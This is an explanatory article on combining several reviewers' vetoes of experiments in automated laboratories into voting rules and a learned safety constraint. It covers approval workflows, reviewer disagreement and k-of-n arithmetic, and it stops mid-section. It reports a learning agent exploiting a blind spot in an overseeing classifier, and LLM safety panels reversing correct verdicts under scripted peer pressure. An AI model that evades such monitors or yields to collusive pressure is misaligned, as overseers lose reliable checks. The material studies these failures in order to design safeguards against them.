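# Combining several reviewers' vetoes of experiments into one learned constraint

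## From several reviewers' vetoes to one constraint

An automated laboratory, often called a self-driving laboratory, couples robotic equipment to software that chooses which experiment to run next. Some proposed experiments could injure people, damage an instrument or release a toxic gas, so a laboratory may have reviewers check proposals before the robot runs them. The reviewers may be chemists, safety officers or other AI models, and each may veto a proposal. Reviewers will sometimes disagree, so the laboratory needs a way to reach one decision from conflicting votes. If the software is to learn from the votes and stop proposing experiments the reviewers would refuse, it also needs a single constraint, which is a function that marks which experiments are off limits, including those no reviewer has seen.

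Much of the quantitative evidence on combining such votes comes from fields like breast screening, where later follow-up shows which reader of an image was right. Laboratories seldom get that check, because a blocked experiment normally never runs.

### How the laboratory picks an experiment

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the self-driving laboratory to Eve, a robot for early drug discovery, and divides the laboratory's cycle into seven steps. The laboratory represents current knowledge, selects the next experiment, translates it into a protocol that machines can carry out, runs it, collects and analyses the data, updates its model, and begins again. The program that selects the experiment is called the *experiment selector*. A veto must come after the selector proposes an experiment and before the robot starts it.

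In chemistry the selector often uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings when every trial is expensive. A statistical model fitted to the results so far predicts the outcome of each candidate experiment and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. An acquisition function then combines the prediction and its uncertainty into a score, which is high if the result looks promising or the trial would improve the model a lot. The selector proposes the candidate with the highest score. The survey *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as a choice from a feasible set that depends on earlier experiments and their results. A constraint learned from vetoes makes that set smaller.

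*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for automated laboratories, uses hard limits. Each requirement becomes a function *c*(*x*) of the laboratory's state *x*, such as its temperatures and pressures, and the state is acceptable only if *c*(*x*) ≤ 0 for every requirement. The materials campaign in *When Less is More* (2025) used a softer method and multiplied each candidate's acquisition score by the probability that the candidate meets the constraints. A candidate with a score of 10 and a probability of 0.2 drops to 2, behind a candidate with a score of 4 and a probability of 0.9, which drops to 3.6. A formula in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) is softer still. It adds the expected usefulness of an experiment to the information the experiment would yield, then subtracts weighted terms for cost and risk.

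These forms behave differently when a dangerous experiment looks very attractive. A high enough score can outweigh a risk penalty or a low but nonzero probability of being allowed, but it cannot outweigh a hard limit. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) points out that nothing in an experiment itself determines which outcomes are objectives and which are constraints, so the designer has to choose. A hard limit fits a veto best, because a veto is a vote that the experiment should not run at all.

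### Where people approve experiments

Self-driving laboratories mainly automate running experiments. According to *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026), a human still decides whether a proposed design is feasible, useful and informative. How often people must weigh in varies widely with the level of autonomy, which King's scale rates from 0 to 5. At level 2, people repeatedly select, approve and intervene. At level 3, they set the objective, available actions and operating boundaries beforehand, and the system runs the loop within those boundaries.

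PUDA, a software layer through which AI agents send commands to laboratory instruments, lets a person approve each hardware action (Ren, Tan and colleagues, *PUDA*, 2026). The agent drafts a protocol, explains the action it intends and waits for approval before sending commands that move instruments, apply voltage, heat a reactor or use up samples. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a tutorial, builds a similar step into the selector. When the campaign calls for human intervention, the selector shows an expert a short list of its best-scoring candidates, and the expert either picks one or rejects them all and suggests something else.

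Approval can also come once per campaign. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent choose which samples on a 28-well plate a chemical analysis instrument would measure. Before the campaign, a researcher approved the objective, the metric, the instrument method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the wells the agent could use, and separately switched on the agent's permission to act. The agent then needed no approval for individual measurements. It submitted 13 wells during the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, which lasted nearly eight and a half hours.

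Software checks refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls, for reasons such as a full queue or a well already waiting. None of these checks assessed whether an experiment was dangerous. Liu and colleagues state explicitly that the checks control what reaches the instrument and leave chemical hazard to a separate assessment. The campaign also exposed a weakness of approving a campaign only once. About 20 minutes after the approval, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record without passing through the approval step.

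A laboratory can mix the two arrangements. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes connecting an agent to a flow-chemistry platform. The agent directs the loop, but a technician on site must certify the physical layout of the vials before any chemistry starts. The same paper cites a catalysis campaign in which human reasoning took 34.7 person-hours over 160 experiments, or about 13 minutes each. Safety review would be only part of that time, but the figure gives an idea of how much time it would take to have five people review every proposal.

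### Why a veto should teach the selector

Suppose the laboratory lets a veto stop only one run. The stopped experiment yields no result, so the selector's statistical model doesn't change and the neighbouring experiments keep their high scores. The selector may well propose one of them next, perhaps the same reaction two degrees cooler, and the reviewers will have to veto again.

Engineers who optimise designs by simulation have a related problem, since some designs make the simulation crash. *Surrogate-based optimization of system architectures subject to hidden constraints* (2025) compares discarding the failed points, giving them made-up values, and training a model to predict which designs will fail. It recommends prediction, based on results from test problems. The two problems are only partly comparable because, unlike a crash, a veto is a judgement and may be wrong.

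Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested the idea with human judgements in *Trial without Error*. A person watched a learning program play Atari games and blocked every move that would have led to an outcome the researchers had defined as catastrophic. The researchers recorded each situation, the attempted move and whether it was blocked, then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over. No catastrophes occurred in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where catastrophes took more varied forms, the rate fell from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001. The researchers also tested a program that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but was not blocked, and it never stopped causing them. In Pong, they traced this to forgetting, because the program had to repeat the mistake occasionally to relearn how bad it was. An experiment selector that keeps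 all its past data should forget less, but the result is a reason for caution about penalties that discourage choices without blocking them.

The time such teaching takes depends on how rare the hazards are. Saunders and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the time a person needs per observation (0.8 seconds for Pong), the number of observations per catastrophe (166), and the number of labelled catastrophes the classifier needs (120). For Pong, this came to a little over four hours. If the program had already learned to avoid most catastrophes, so that only one observation in 100,000 showed one, the labelling would have taken 110 days. A laboratory should expect the same effect, because as its selector improves, reviewers see fewer hazardous proposals and new examples to learn from become scarce.

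The Road Runner experiment also showed how much the labels matter. With an early version of the Blocker, the program found a corner of the screen where the Blocker failed to recognise the danger, and deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers went back to the 20,000 frames of training data, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell by a factor of 20. Each label in this simple game reflected a single overseer's decision. When five reviewers give conflicting answers about a reaction, somebody has to work out which labels are wrong before correcting them.

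For laboratories, this is still mostly a plan. Ren and colleagues suggest that PUDA's stored records, including human approvals, could one day be used to train models that operate physical laboratories, but they report no such training.

### Vetoes, errors and the constraint

A *veto* is one reviewer's vote that a proposed experiment should not run. A *lone veto* is one that no other reviewer of the same proposal shares. The experiment is either hazardous or safe, but nobody knows for certain which at the time of the vote.

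A *missed hazard* is a hazardous experiment that the combined decision allows, and a *false block* is a safe experiment that it stops. Let *v* = 1 denote a reviewer's veto and *z* = 1 a hazardous experiment. A reviewer's *sensitivity* is the probability of vetoing a hazardous experiment, P(*v* = 1 | *z* = 1), and the *false-veto rate* is the probability of vetoing a safe one, P(*v* = 1 | *z* = 0). Both rates are needed to judge a reviewer, because one who vetoed everything would have a sensitivity of 1 but would be useless.

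A voting rule turns the reviewers' votes on a proposal into a decision about that proposal alone. The *constraint* takes a description of an experiment (reagents, amounts, temperature, vessel) and determines whether the selector may run it, whether or not anyone has voted on it. If the reviewers stop a reaction in a sealed vial at 90 °C, for example, the constraint determines whether the laboratory may run the reaction at 80 °C or in a vented flask. It can be wrong even if every vote was right, because it has to generalise from a limited number of examples.

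An invented example helps compare ways of combining votes. A selector proposes 1,000 experiments, of which 20 are hazardous and 980 are safe. Five reviewers vote on every proposal, each with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a false-veto rate of 0.05. Among the hazardous experiments, and separately among the safe ones, the reviewers' votes are independent. Independence is the most doubtful assumption, since chemists with the same training are likely to overlook the same things. Equal sensitivity is also a simplification, and it is badly wrong when only one reviewer has the expertise to recognise a particular hazard.

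Suppose four reviewers approve a reaction and the fifth vetoes it after noticing that it gives off gas in a sealed vessel, which could burst. If one veto is enough to block an experiment, the laboratory avoids this risk but also loses every safe experiment that any single reviewer vetoes by mistake. If blocking takes a majority, the laboratory can still run those safe experiments, but it also runs the dangerous reaction.

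If a constraint rules out too many experiments, the whole campaign can fail. In *When Less is More*, the optimiser's first run failed completely, and in the second the researchers had to loosen their limits on stiffness and impact strength step by step before the selector could propose any batch of experiments. Those limits concerned product quality, and an overcomplicated model contributed to the problem, but a safety constraint that forbids too much would also leave a selector with nothing to propose.

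### Three places to combine the votes

One option is to combine the votes in the training labels. For each past proposal, a voting rule turns the five votes into a single label, hazardous or safe, and the laboratory trains the constraint on those labels. This requires only one model and stays close to the set-up that Saunders and colleagues used with a single overseer. The gas-forming reaction illustrates the drawback. A majority rule labels it safe, so the model learns that gas in a sealed vessel is acceptable.

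The laboratory can instead train a separate model of each reviewer to predict, from an experiment's description, whether that reviewer would veto it. It then combines the five predictions whenever the selector considers a candidate. This preserves the fifth reviewer's objection, and the model of that reviewer may extend it to similar reactions. The model may also extend the reviewer's mistakes, and it has only one person's vetoes to learn from. When combining the predictions, an engineer can also fix the voting rule without noticing. *Safe-SDL* combines its limits by intersection, so breaking any one of them makes a state unsafe. That is natural for temperature and pressure, but combining five reviewer models the same way lets any one of them block an experiment.

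Finally, the laboratory can combine votes at run time. The selector proposes an experiment, the reviewers vote on it, and a rule turns their votes into a decision before the robot starts. Reviewers can then consider facts missing from the training data, such as a relief valve that failed inspection that morning. Every proposal takes reviewers' time, though less when some reviewers are AI models. The selector also learns nothing from the votes unless the laboratory adds them to the labels or uses them to update the reviewer models.

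Many laboratories would probably want to use a trained constraint to screen out most of the bad proposals and live votes to decide on the rest. A laboratory that records how each reviewer voted on each proposal can later recompute its labels under a different rule or start training separate models of its reviewers. If it records only the final decisions, it has to keep the rule it began with.

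## Collecting vetoes in a form that can be combined

A bare list of votes lets a laboratory try different voting rules later, but it doesn't explain why the votes differ. Two vetoes of the same reaction may concern different dangers, and an empty box may mean that a reviewer found nothing wrong or was on holiday. The laboratory has to collect this information at the time of the vote, because few reviewers will remember months later why they objected. For the gas-forming reaction in a sealed vessel, one record could look like this:

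| Field | Example entry | Why the laboratory needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Reviewer 5 | To estimate how often each reviewer is right |
| Proposal version | Reaction 212, version 3 | To tie the vote to exact amounts, temperature and vessel |
| Vote | Veto (other codes: approved, not competent to judge, not reviewed) | To keep a missing vote from passing as an approval |
| Hazard type | Pressure from released gas | To see whether two vetoes concern the same danger |
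| Severity | 4 out of 5, could injure someone nearby | To apply stricter limits to worse outcomes |
| Confidence | 30% chance that the vessel bursts | To tell a firm objection from a suspicion |
| Change that would lift the veto | Use a vented flask | To show where the reviewer thinks the danger ends |

The review form should have separate fields for severity and confidence. One reviewer may be nearly certain that a vial will crack, while another sees a 1% chance of a fatal explosion, and a single score for "how bad is this?" could make the two look alike. Reviewers who approve an experiment should fill in both fields too. Otherwise the laboratory can't tell whether they missed the danger or noticed it and thought it acceptable.

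It is worth having reviewers write down what change would lift the veto, even though this takes them longer. From "Use a vented flask", the laboratory learns that the problem is the vessel rather than the reagents. Without that note, a constraint might need many more vetoes to capture the difference. The vented version still has to go through review as a new proposal, since the reviewer may find something else wrong with it. Version numbers also stop an old approval from covering a later change, such as the higher injection limit that the researcher set after approval in the campaign run by Liu and colleagues.

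### Missing votes are not approvals

A reviewer who doesn't veto a proposal may have approved it, lacked the knowledge to judge it, or never opened it. Suppose the sealed-vessel reaction goes to five reviewers. One vetoes it, one approves it, one doesn't know the chemistry, and two never open it. Software that counts everything except a veto as approval will store one veto and four approvals, even though only two reviewers judged the reaction and they disagreed.

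Counting silence as approval also distorts the estimates of each reviewer's reliability. In the invented example of 1,000 proposals, each reviewer vetoes 70% of the hazardous experiments and 5% of the safe ones. If each reviewer gets to only 60% of the proposals, chosen at random, their apparent sensitivity drops to 42% (0.6 × 70%) and their apparent false-veto rate to 3%. A rule that blocks an experiment on three vetoes out of five would then miss about 13 of the 20 hazardous experiments, compared with about 3 if every reviewer had voted on every proposal.

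Leaving missing votes out of the count avoids bias only if they are missing at random, and often they aren't. Reviewers are more likely to skip proposals that are long or outside their field, and those may be the ones where a hazard is easy to overlook. So a laboratory also needs a minimum number of votes from competent reviewers before it releases an experiment.

A reviewer who can't assess an experiment can say so with the "not competent to judge" code. In the United States, Institutional Animal Care and Use Committees review research on animals. Pippin, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional animal care and use committees and the challenges of evaluating animal research proposals*, point out that the law doesn't require committee members to have expertise in the research they review, and that most US research institutions now allow a single member to approve a proposal. An approval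 from someone who didn't understand the experiment shouldn't count the same as one from a specialist, but the laboratory can only tell them apart if the form includes this code.

### How far reviewers of experiments agree

These committees also provide rare data on how consistently people review proposed experiments. In *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, Plous and Herzog (2001) recruited a random sample of 50 committees. Each committee submitted three animal-behaviour protocols it had recently reviewed, and another participating committee reviewed each of these 150 protocols again. The researchers removed anything that would identify the university or the people involved. A committee could approve a protocol as written, approve it with conditions, defer the decision until it had more information, or reject it (*Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols*, 2001).

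The two committees' decisions were statistically unrelated. Hal Herzog said in a talk on PBS Wisconsin that the second committee reached a different decision 79% of the time, and that the first committee had approved 16 of the 17 protocols that the second disapproved.

With only 17 disapprovals in the second round, most of the 79% must come from smaller differences, such as approving a protocol as written or approving it with conditions. The 16 first-round approvals out of 17 are about what chance alone would produce, because the committees had approved 98% of their own protocols, according to Hansen, Goodman and Chandna (2012), in *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions*. The second reviews were also generally harsher, although *Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols* reports that this did not fully account for the lack of agreement.

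Each committee's decision combines its members' views, so comparing committees doesn't directly measure individual reviewers. The project therefore collected individual judgements too. According to its grant abstract on Grantome, the plan was for about 500 members to rate the proposals. Herzog said that members of the same committee agreed poorly about the decision, the quality of the design, the clarity of the proposal and its scientific value, but did agree about how much pain and suffering the experiment involved.

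These results are a good reason not to treat one reviewer's overall verdict as a stable measurement. Nobody had a correct answer to compare the verdicts with, so the results can't show which reviewers were right, or what any reviewer's sensitivity or false-veto rate was. Agreement about pain doesn't prove accuracy, because reviewers can share a mistake. The committees were also weighing animal welfare against scientific benefit, which is a different task from spotting a vessel that might burst.

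### Why reviewers disagree

Some disagreements come from slips, such as reading 50 mL as 5 mL or clicking the wrong button. Slips are more or less random, so collecting more votes, or asking the same reviewer again a week later, tends to cancel them out. Averaging works well for slips but badly when two careful reviewers would disagree in the same way every time.

An ambiguous rule can make reviewers disagree. If the laboratory forbids "large-scale" exothermic reactions (reactions that give off heat), one chemist may apply the ban at 20 grams and another at 200. Collecting more votes would only show which reading is more popular. The remedy is to rewrite the rule, preferably with a number in it, and ask the reviewers to vote again.

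Evidence from the animal-research committees offers some support for this. Varga (2013), in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, notes that individual reviewers agreed on expected pain, the one aspect for which they had detailed classification criteria. But criteria don't guarantee agreement. Herzog asked three members of his own committee to place a study of wild sparrows in one of three official pain categories, and each chose a different one. The proposals can also be unclear. Plous and Herzog report that reviewers found 61% of the protocols hard to understand, poorly designed, or unconvincing about the type and number of animals.

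Reviewers may also know about different hazards. The fifth reviewer vetoes the sealed-vessel reaction because she knows that it releases gas, while the other four approve it because they don't know this. Averaging the votes would lose the most useful information in them. Her colleagues need to see her reason and a reference for it, then vote again. If nobody else can assess her reason, the laboratory needs a rule for whose vote counts on each type of hazard.

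Reviewers may agree on the facts and still differ in how much risk they accept. Two chemists may both estimate a 2% chance that a vessel will burst, but only one may consider that too high. A majority vote would then make the laboratory's risk tolerance depend on who happened to be on the panel. Whoever is responsible for the laboratory should instead set one limit, and reviewers should estimate the probability and severity of harm to compare with it.

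*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026), a study of online hate speech, shows how to look for differences in tolerance. It uses posts that three people had each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal, highlighting the words behind their decision. The labellers disagreed on 950 posts in the test set, and on 405 of those (42.6%) the only dispute was whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. In 58.2% of the pairs who split over hateful and offensive, the words both people highlighted made up at least half of all the words either highlighted. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

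This looks more like people using different thresholds than reading carelessly. But with only three labellers per post, Muhumuza and colleagues cannot rule out that some splits came from one person misreading. They recommend replacing the choice between hateful and offensive with a graded scale, for example from 1 to 5.

A laboratory can make a similar check with its veto records. If two reviewers name the same hazard with similar severity and confidence but vote differently, they probably differ in how much risk they tolerate. If one names a hazard that the other never mentions, the cause is more likely a difference in knowledge or a slip, and asking the second reviewer will usually show which.

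### Vetoes that have nothing to do with safety

Reviewers also veto experiments that look pointless or too expensive. If a chemist vetoes several reactions because palladium is expensive, and the laboratory records those as safety vetoes, the constraint may learn that palladium is dangerous. It would then keep blocking palladium even after the price fell or the budget grew.

Pooling these objections would also make the safety votes look less reliable than they are if scientific value divides laboratory reviewers as it divided members of the animal-research committees. Those members agreed about pain but not about scientific value. Rebecca Dresser had found something similar in 1989, when she gave four made-up protocols to 32 committees. According to Varga's summary, the committees generally agreed that the protocols needed changes to reduce pain and distress, but agreed less on how to assess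 whether using the animals was justified.

Cost and expected value belong in the selector's score, where a promising result can outweigh them. The form can still let reviewers object on these grounds, provided it records those objections in a separate field that is kept out of the constraint.

### Voting before seeing other votes

Reviewers should vote before they see anyone else's vote. If four people copy the first vote, the laboratory has five votes but only one person's judgement, and the count alone doesn't show this. A reviewer who has just watched four colleagues approve may keep a doubt to herself, or four reviewers may repeat a colleague's mistaken veto.

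Animal-research committees often discuss proposals in person and vote openly. Hansen and colleagues, two of whom worked for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, which campaigns against animal experiments, argue that members may be reluctant to criticise the work of friends and peers in that setting. They didn't test this, but they cite reports from committee members from outside the institution who felt intimidated or ignored.

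The evidence about AI reviewers is firmer. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, had six open-weight language models judge whether items such as prompts and dialogue turns were safe. Each model judged an item alone, then again after reading a message in which six invented peers either gave the wrong answer or abstained. The panel flagged an item as unsafe when at least four of the six models did.

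When the models voted alone, the panel wrongly flagged 21.6% of the harmless items. After the models read that their peers considered the item unsafe, the panel flagged every harmless item in all six datasets. Peers' abstentions also raised the rate, to 43.0%, although some of that increase may come from asking the models twice. One harmless item was a question about the best way to gut a fish, which all six models called safe when voting alone and unsafe after reading that their peers considered it unsafe.

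The models followed a push towards "unsafe" 75.3% of the time and a push towards "safe" only 16.8%. The panel's misses therefore hardly changed, rising from 6.3% of harmful items with silent peers to 7.7% after the wrong message. A laboratory using such a panel would mostly see extra false blocks, but it couldn't rely on the influence always favouring caution. When a single "senior" reviewer declared harmful items safe, one model reversed 99.4% of its correct verdicts, another reversed 75.8%, and two reversed none.

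The models were fairly small and read scripted messages rather than full discussions. A smaller test of four OpenAI models gave widely varying results. An instruction to think independently recovered only 44% of the changed verdicts in the one model where Hu and Qu could measure this reliably. Hu and Qu suggest keeping each reviewer's context separate, so a laboratory should give each AI reviewer the proposal without the other reviewers' comments or a summary of them. Separate voting won't remove blind spots the reviewers already share, which matter when the laboratory estimates the reviewers' reliability.

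Discussion is still useful after the first votes are in, when reviewers can read one another's reasons and vote again. The laboratory should store both votes so that it can see what each reviewer noticed alone and whether the others' reasons persuaded anyone.

### Correcting public votes with a few private ones

Some laboratories will already have years of decisions made by a show of hands. Adachi, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus*, propose a way to correct such votes for social influence. Their method combines many public votes, which are easy to collect but open to influence, with a few private votes, which they assume are hard to collect but free of influence.

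The method represents each person's private opinion of an option as a number, *u*. Their public opinion, *v*, is a weighted average of everyone's private opinions, so *v* = *Au*. Each row of the table *A* holds one person's weights, which add up to 1. In an example from Adachi and colleagues, an influential person puts a weight of 0.9 on their own opinion and 0.1 on a follower's, while the follower puts 0.6 on the influential person's opinion and 0.4 on their own.

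Suppose those weights apply to concern about an experiment, and the influential person's private concern is 0 while the follower's is 10. In public, the influential person expresses 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the follower expresses 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, less than half of their private concern. Anyone who knows the weights can work backwards from 1 and 4 to recover 0 and 10.

The weights are unknown at first, so the method asks for both public and private votes and estimates the weights from the differences between the two. Adachi and colleagues prove that these estimates improve faster than the estimates of people's opinions. The method can therefore gradually replace private votes with corrected public ones.

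They also prove that the choice of voting rule can't solve the problem by itself. They consider a broad family of rules that add up opinions using positive weights. Unless everyone privately prefers the same option, no rule in this family will pick the right option under every possible pattern of influence.

The correction can amplify errors. In the example with two people, an error of 1 in the follower's public score becomes an error of 3 in the recovered opinion, and the amplification grows as the two rows of weights become more alike. The model also treats all influence as distortion. If a reviewer changes her vote because a colleague has told her about the gas, she has learned something, but the correction would push her recovered opinion back toward the one she held before.

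Adachi and colleagues tested the method on tasks such as thermal comfort and travel negotiation, using votes that compared two options. A veto concerns a single proposal, so the model would need adapting before a laboratory could use it. There is little reason to adapt it for new proposals, because a form that hides the other votes makes private voting almost as easy as a show of hands. For old decisions, the laboratory could ask its reviewers to vote again privately on a sample of past proposals and see how often their answers change.

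## Choosing a voting rule from the costs of the two errors

The simplest way to combine five reviewers' separate votes on a proposal is to count the vetoes. A *k-of-n rule* blocks an experiment when at least *k* of its *n* reviewers veto it. It is called the *any-veto rule* when *k* = 1 and a majority rule when *k* is above *n*/2. Lowering *k* blocks more hazardous experiments but also more safe ones, so the right *k* depends on how bad it is to allow a hazardous experiment compared with blocking a safe one.

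### Counting the errors of a k-of-n rule

Suppose *n* reviewers vote independently, each with sensitivity *s* and false-veto rate *f*. The probability that exactly *i* of them veto a hazardous experiment is C(*n*, *i*) *s*ⁱ(1 − *s*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* reviewers out of *n*. The rule misses a hazard when fewer than *k* reviewers veto it, and it makes a false block when *k* or more veto a safe experiment:

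P(missed hazard) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *s*ⁱ(1 − *s*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 0 to *k* − 1

P(false block) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *f*ⁱ(1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for *i* from *k* to *n*

In the invented example, five reviewers each have a sensitivity of 0.70 and a false-veto rate of 0.05. Under a 2-of-5 rule, the laboratory misses a hazard if nobody vetoes it (0.3⁵ = 0.0024) or if exactly one person does (5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ = 0.0284). Those add up to 0.031, or about 0.6 of the 20 hazards. The same calculation for every *k* gives:

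| Rule | Missed hazards, out of 20 | False blocks, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 (any veto) | 0.05 | 222 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.6 | 22 |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 of 5 | 9.4 | 0.03 |
| 5 of 5 (unanimous) | 16.6 | 0.0003 |

Requiring two vetoes to block an experiment, instead of one, lets through about 200 more safe experiments and roughly 0.5 more hazards. Requiring a majority instead of two vetoes lets through only 21 more safe experiments and 2.6 more hazards.

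The any-veto rule blocks more safe experiments as the panel grows. A safe experiment goes ahead only if all *n* reviewers approve it, so the probability of a false block is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, where *f* is each reviewer's false-veto rate. If *f* is 5%, that probability is 14% for three reviewers, 23% for five, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. A laboratory that doubles its panel from five to ten and keeps the any-veto rule blocks about 170 more safe experiments and catches, on average, 0.05 more hazards.

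Extra reviewers help if the laboratory also raises *k*. A 3-of-10 rule misses 0.03 hazards and blocks 11 safe experiments, both fewer than when any one of five reviewers can veto. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, give a similar example with four sensors, each with a 95% chance of detecting a target and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Requiring two detections raises the system's detection rate to 99.95% and cuts its false alarm rate to 1.4%. They prove that three is the smallest number of identical sensors that can improve on both of a single sensor's rates.

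### The same arithmetic in industrial shutdown systems

Chemical plants have long used k-of-n rules to decide when sensors should shut down a process. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, divide the failures of these systems into two types: not acting when they should, and acting when nothing is wrong, which engineers call a spurious trip. These correspond to missed hazards and false blocks in experiment review.

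In a 1-of-2 arrangement, either sensor can stop the process. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) takes as its baseline a single device with a 3.3% chance of failing when needed. If two such devices fail independently, both fail about 0.1% of the time (0.033²). But Instrumentation Tools' *1oo2 Voting Architecture* notes that using two devices also doubles the number of spurious trips, because a fault in either one is enough to stop the plant.

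Many plants prefer 2-of-3. This rule misses a real emergency if any of the three pairs of sensors fails together, so the chance of a miss is about three times that of 1-of-2, or 0.3%. Spurious trips are also about three times as common as under 2-of-2, where both sensors must call for a shutdown. But 2-of-3 compares well with a single sensor on both counts, according to Instrumentation Tools' *2oo3 Voting Architecture*. Moving from 1-of-2 to 2-of-3 gives up some protection in return for far fewer interruptions, much like a laboratory's move from any veto to 2-of-5.

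The industrial standard IEC 61511 requires engineers to specify an acceptable rate of spurious trips. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, complains that safety engineers often concentrate on failures to act and don't know what a spurious trip rate is. A laboratory could easily overlook false blocks in the same way, because they leave no visible damage like the broken glass from a missed hazard. It should write down acceptable rates for both missed hazards and false blocks before it picks a voting rule.

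The comparison is limited because reviewers look for different things, while three pressure sensors on one pipe measure the same quantity. Engineers can also test each sensor against a known pressure, but few laboratories have a stock of experiments with known answers to test reviewers on.

### Why Condorcet's theorem does not settle it

The best-known argument for majority voting is a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it as applying to majority votes on questions with two possible answers, under simple assumptions about the voters' competence and independence. If voters judge independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, the majority's accuracy rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. When each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among five is right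 84% of the time, and a vote among 25 is right 98% of the time.

Condorcet's theorem gives each voter a single accuracy, but a reviewer has two, one for hazardous experiments and one for safe ones. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, show that averaging the two can be badly misleading. Suppose 2% of experiments are hazardous and the hazards are hard to spot, so each reviewer catches only 40% of them. Each reviewer is still right about 94% of the time, because most experiments are safe and most reviewers approve them. But a majority of five misses 68% of the hazards, a majority of 15 misses 79% and a majority of 25 misses 85%, even though the theorem, applied to the 94% average, seems to imply that majorities will be excellent. As the panel grows, its overall accuracy approaches 98%, the same accuracy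 as approving every experiment.

Marshall and colleagues show that a large group can do well both on cases that call for action and on cases that don't only if the fraction of votes needed to act lies between the false-positive rate and the true-positive rate. With a false-veto rate of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 0.40, a threshold of one-fifth of the panel meets this condition. Requiring 5 vetoes from a panel of 25 misses just under 1% of the hazards and blocks just under 1% of the safe experiments. A rule that lets any single veto block an experiment fails the condition once the panel has 20 or more members, because one vote is then at most 5% of the panel.

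AI reviewers may need a low threshold because they seldom object. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, asked 14 language models to check feedback that language models had written on faulty student programs. The models usually accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but most caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback, while rejecting any item that drew at least four objections caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid items. Jain and colleagues could choose four only because human experts had already labelled a large set of answers, which took more than 200 hours for the five models the study added. Program feedback also differs greatly from chemical safety, so a laboratory shouldn't copy the threshold of four.

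For the five reviewers in the running example, the condition from Marshall and colleagues doesn't settle which rule to use, because one fifth, two fifths and three fifths all lie between 0.05 and 0.70. Total accuracy is highest under the majority rule, with only 4.4 errors per 1,000 proposals, but this measure counts a lost experiment and a burst vessel as equally bad. By the same measure, the 2-of-5 rule, with 23 errors, is worse than approving everything, with 20.

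### Setting the block threshold

To bring in the costs, let *p* be the probability that a proposal is hazardous, given the votes. Let c_miss be the cost of running a hazardous experiment and c_block the cost of stopping a safe one. Running the experiment has an expected cost of *p* × c_miss, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × c_block. The laboratory should stop it when the first is larger, which means when

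*p* > c_block / (c_block + c_miss)

The right-hand side is the *block threshold*. If a missed hazard costs as much as 99 false blocks, the threshold is 1%. The rule is an instance of choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost, a general principle that *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states for classifiers.

A hazardous experiment doesn't always end in an accident, so c_miss should be an average over the possible outcomes. If one run in ten of a hazardous reaction bursts its vessel, c_miss is roughly a tenth of the cost of a burst. c_miss can also differ between proposals, so the block threshold should be lower where reviewers have recorded a higher severity. c_block can differ too. For example, it is small when a reviewer suggests a vented flask and the chemist can run nearly the same experiment tomorrow.

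### Turning votes into a probability

Bayes' rule gives *p* and is easiest to apply using odds, the probability of hazard divided by the probability of safety. Before anyone votes, the odds are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Each vote multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that vote on a hazardous experiment divided by its probability on a safe one. A veto multiplies them by *s*/*f* = 0.70/0.05 = 14, and an approval multiplies them by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*) = 0.30/0.95 = 0.316.

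Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. This gives the *weighted vote*, in which every reviewer can have different rates. The laboratory blocks an experiment when

log(prior odds) + Σ log(likelihood ratio of each vote) > log(c_block / c_miss)

If only one of five reviewers vetoes an experiment, the odds that it is hazardous are (1/49) × 14 × 0.316⁴ ≈ 0.0028, a probability of about 0.28%. The veto multiplies the odds by 14, but the four approvals together divide them by about 100. The laboratory should block on a lone veto only if missing a hazard is more than about 350 times as bad as blocking a safe experiment.

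That figure also follows from counting cases. Of the 1,000 proposals, about 200 safe ones and 0.57 hazardous ones receive exactly one veto, which is 352 safe experiments for each hazardous one. The next table shows the same calculation for every possible number of vetoes.

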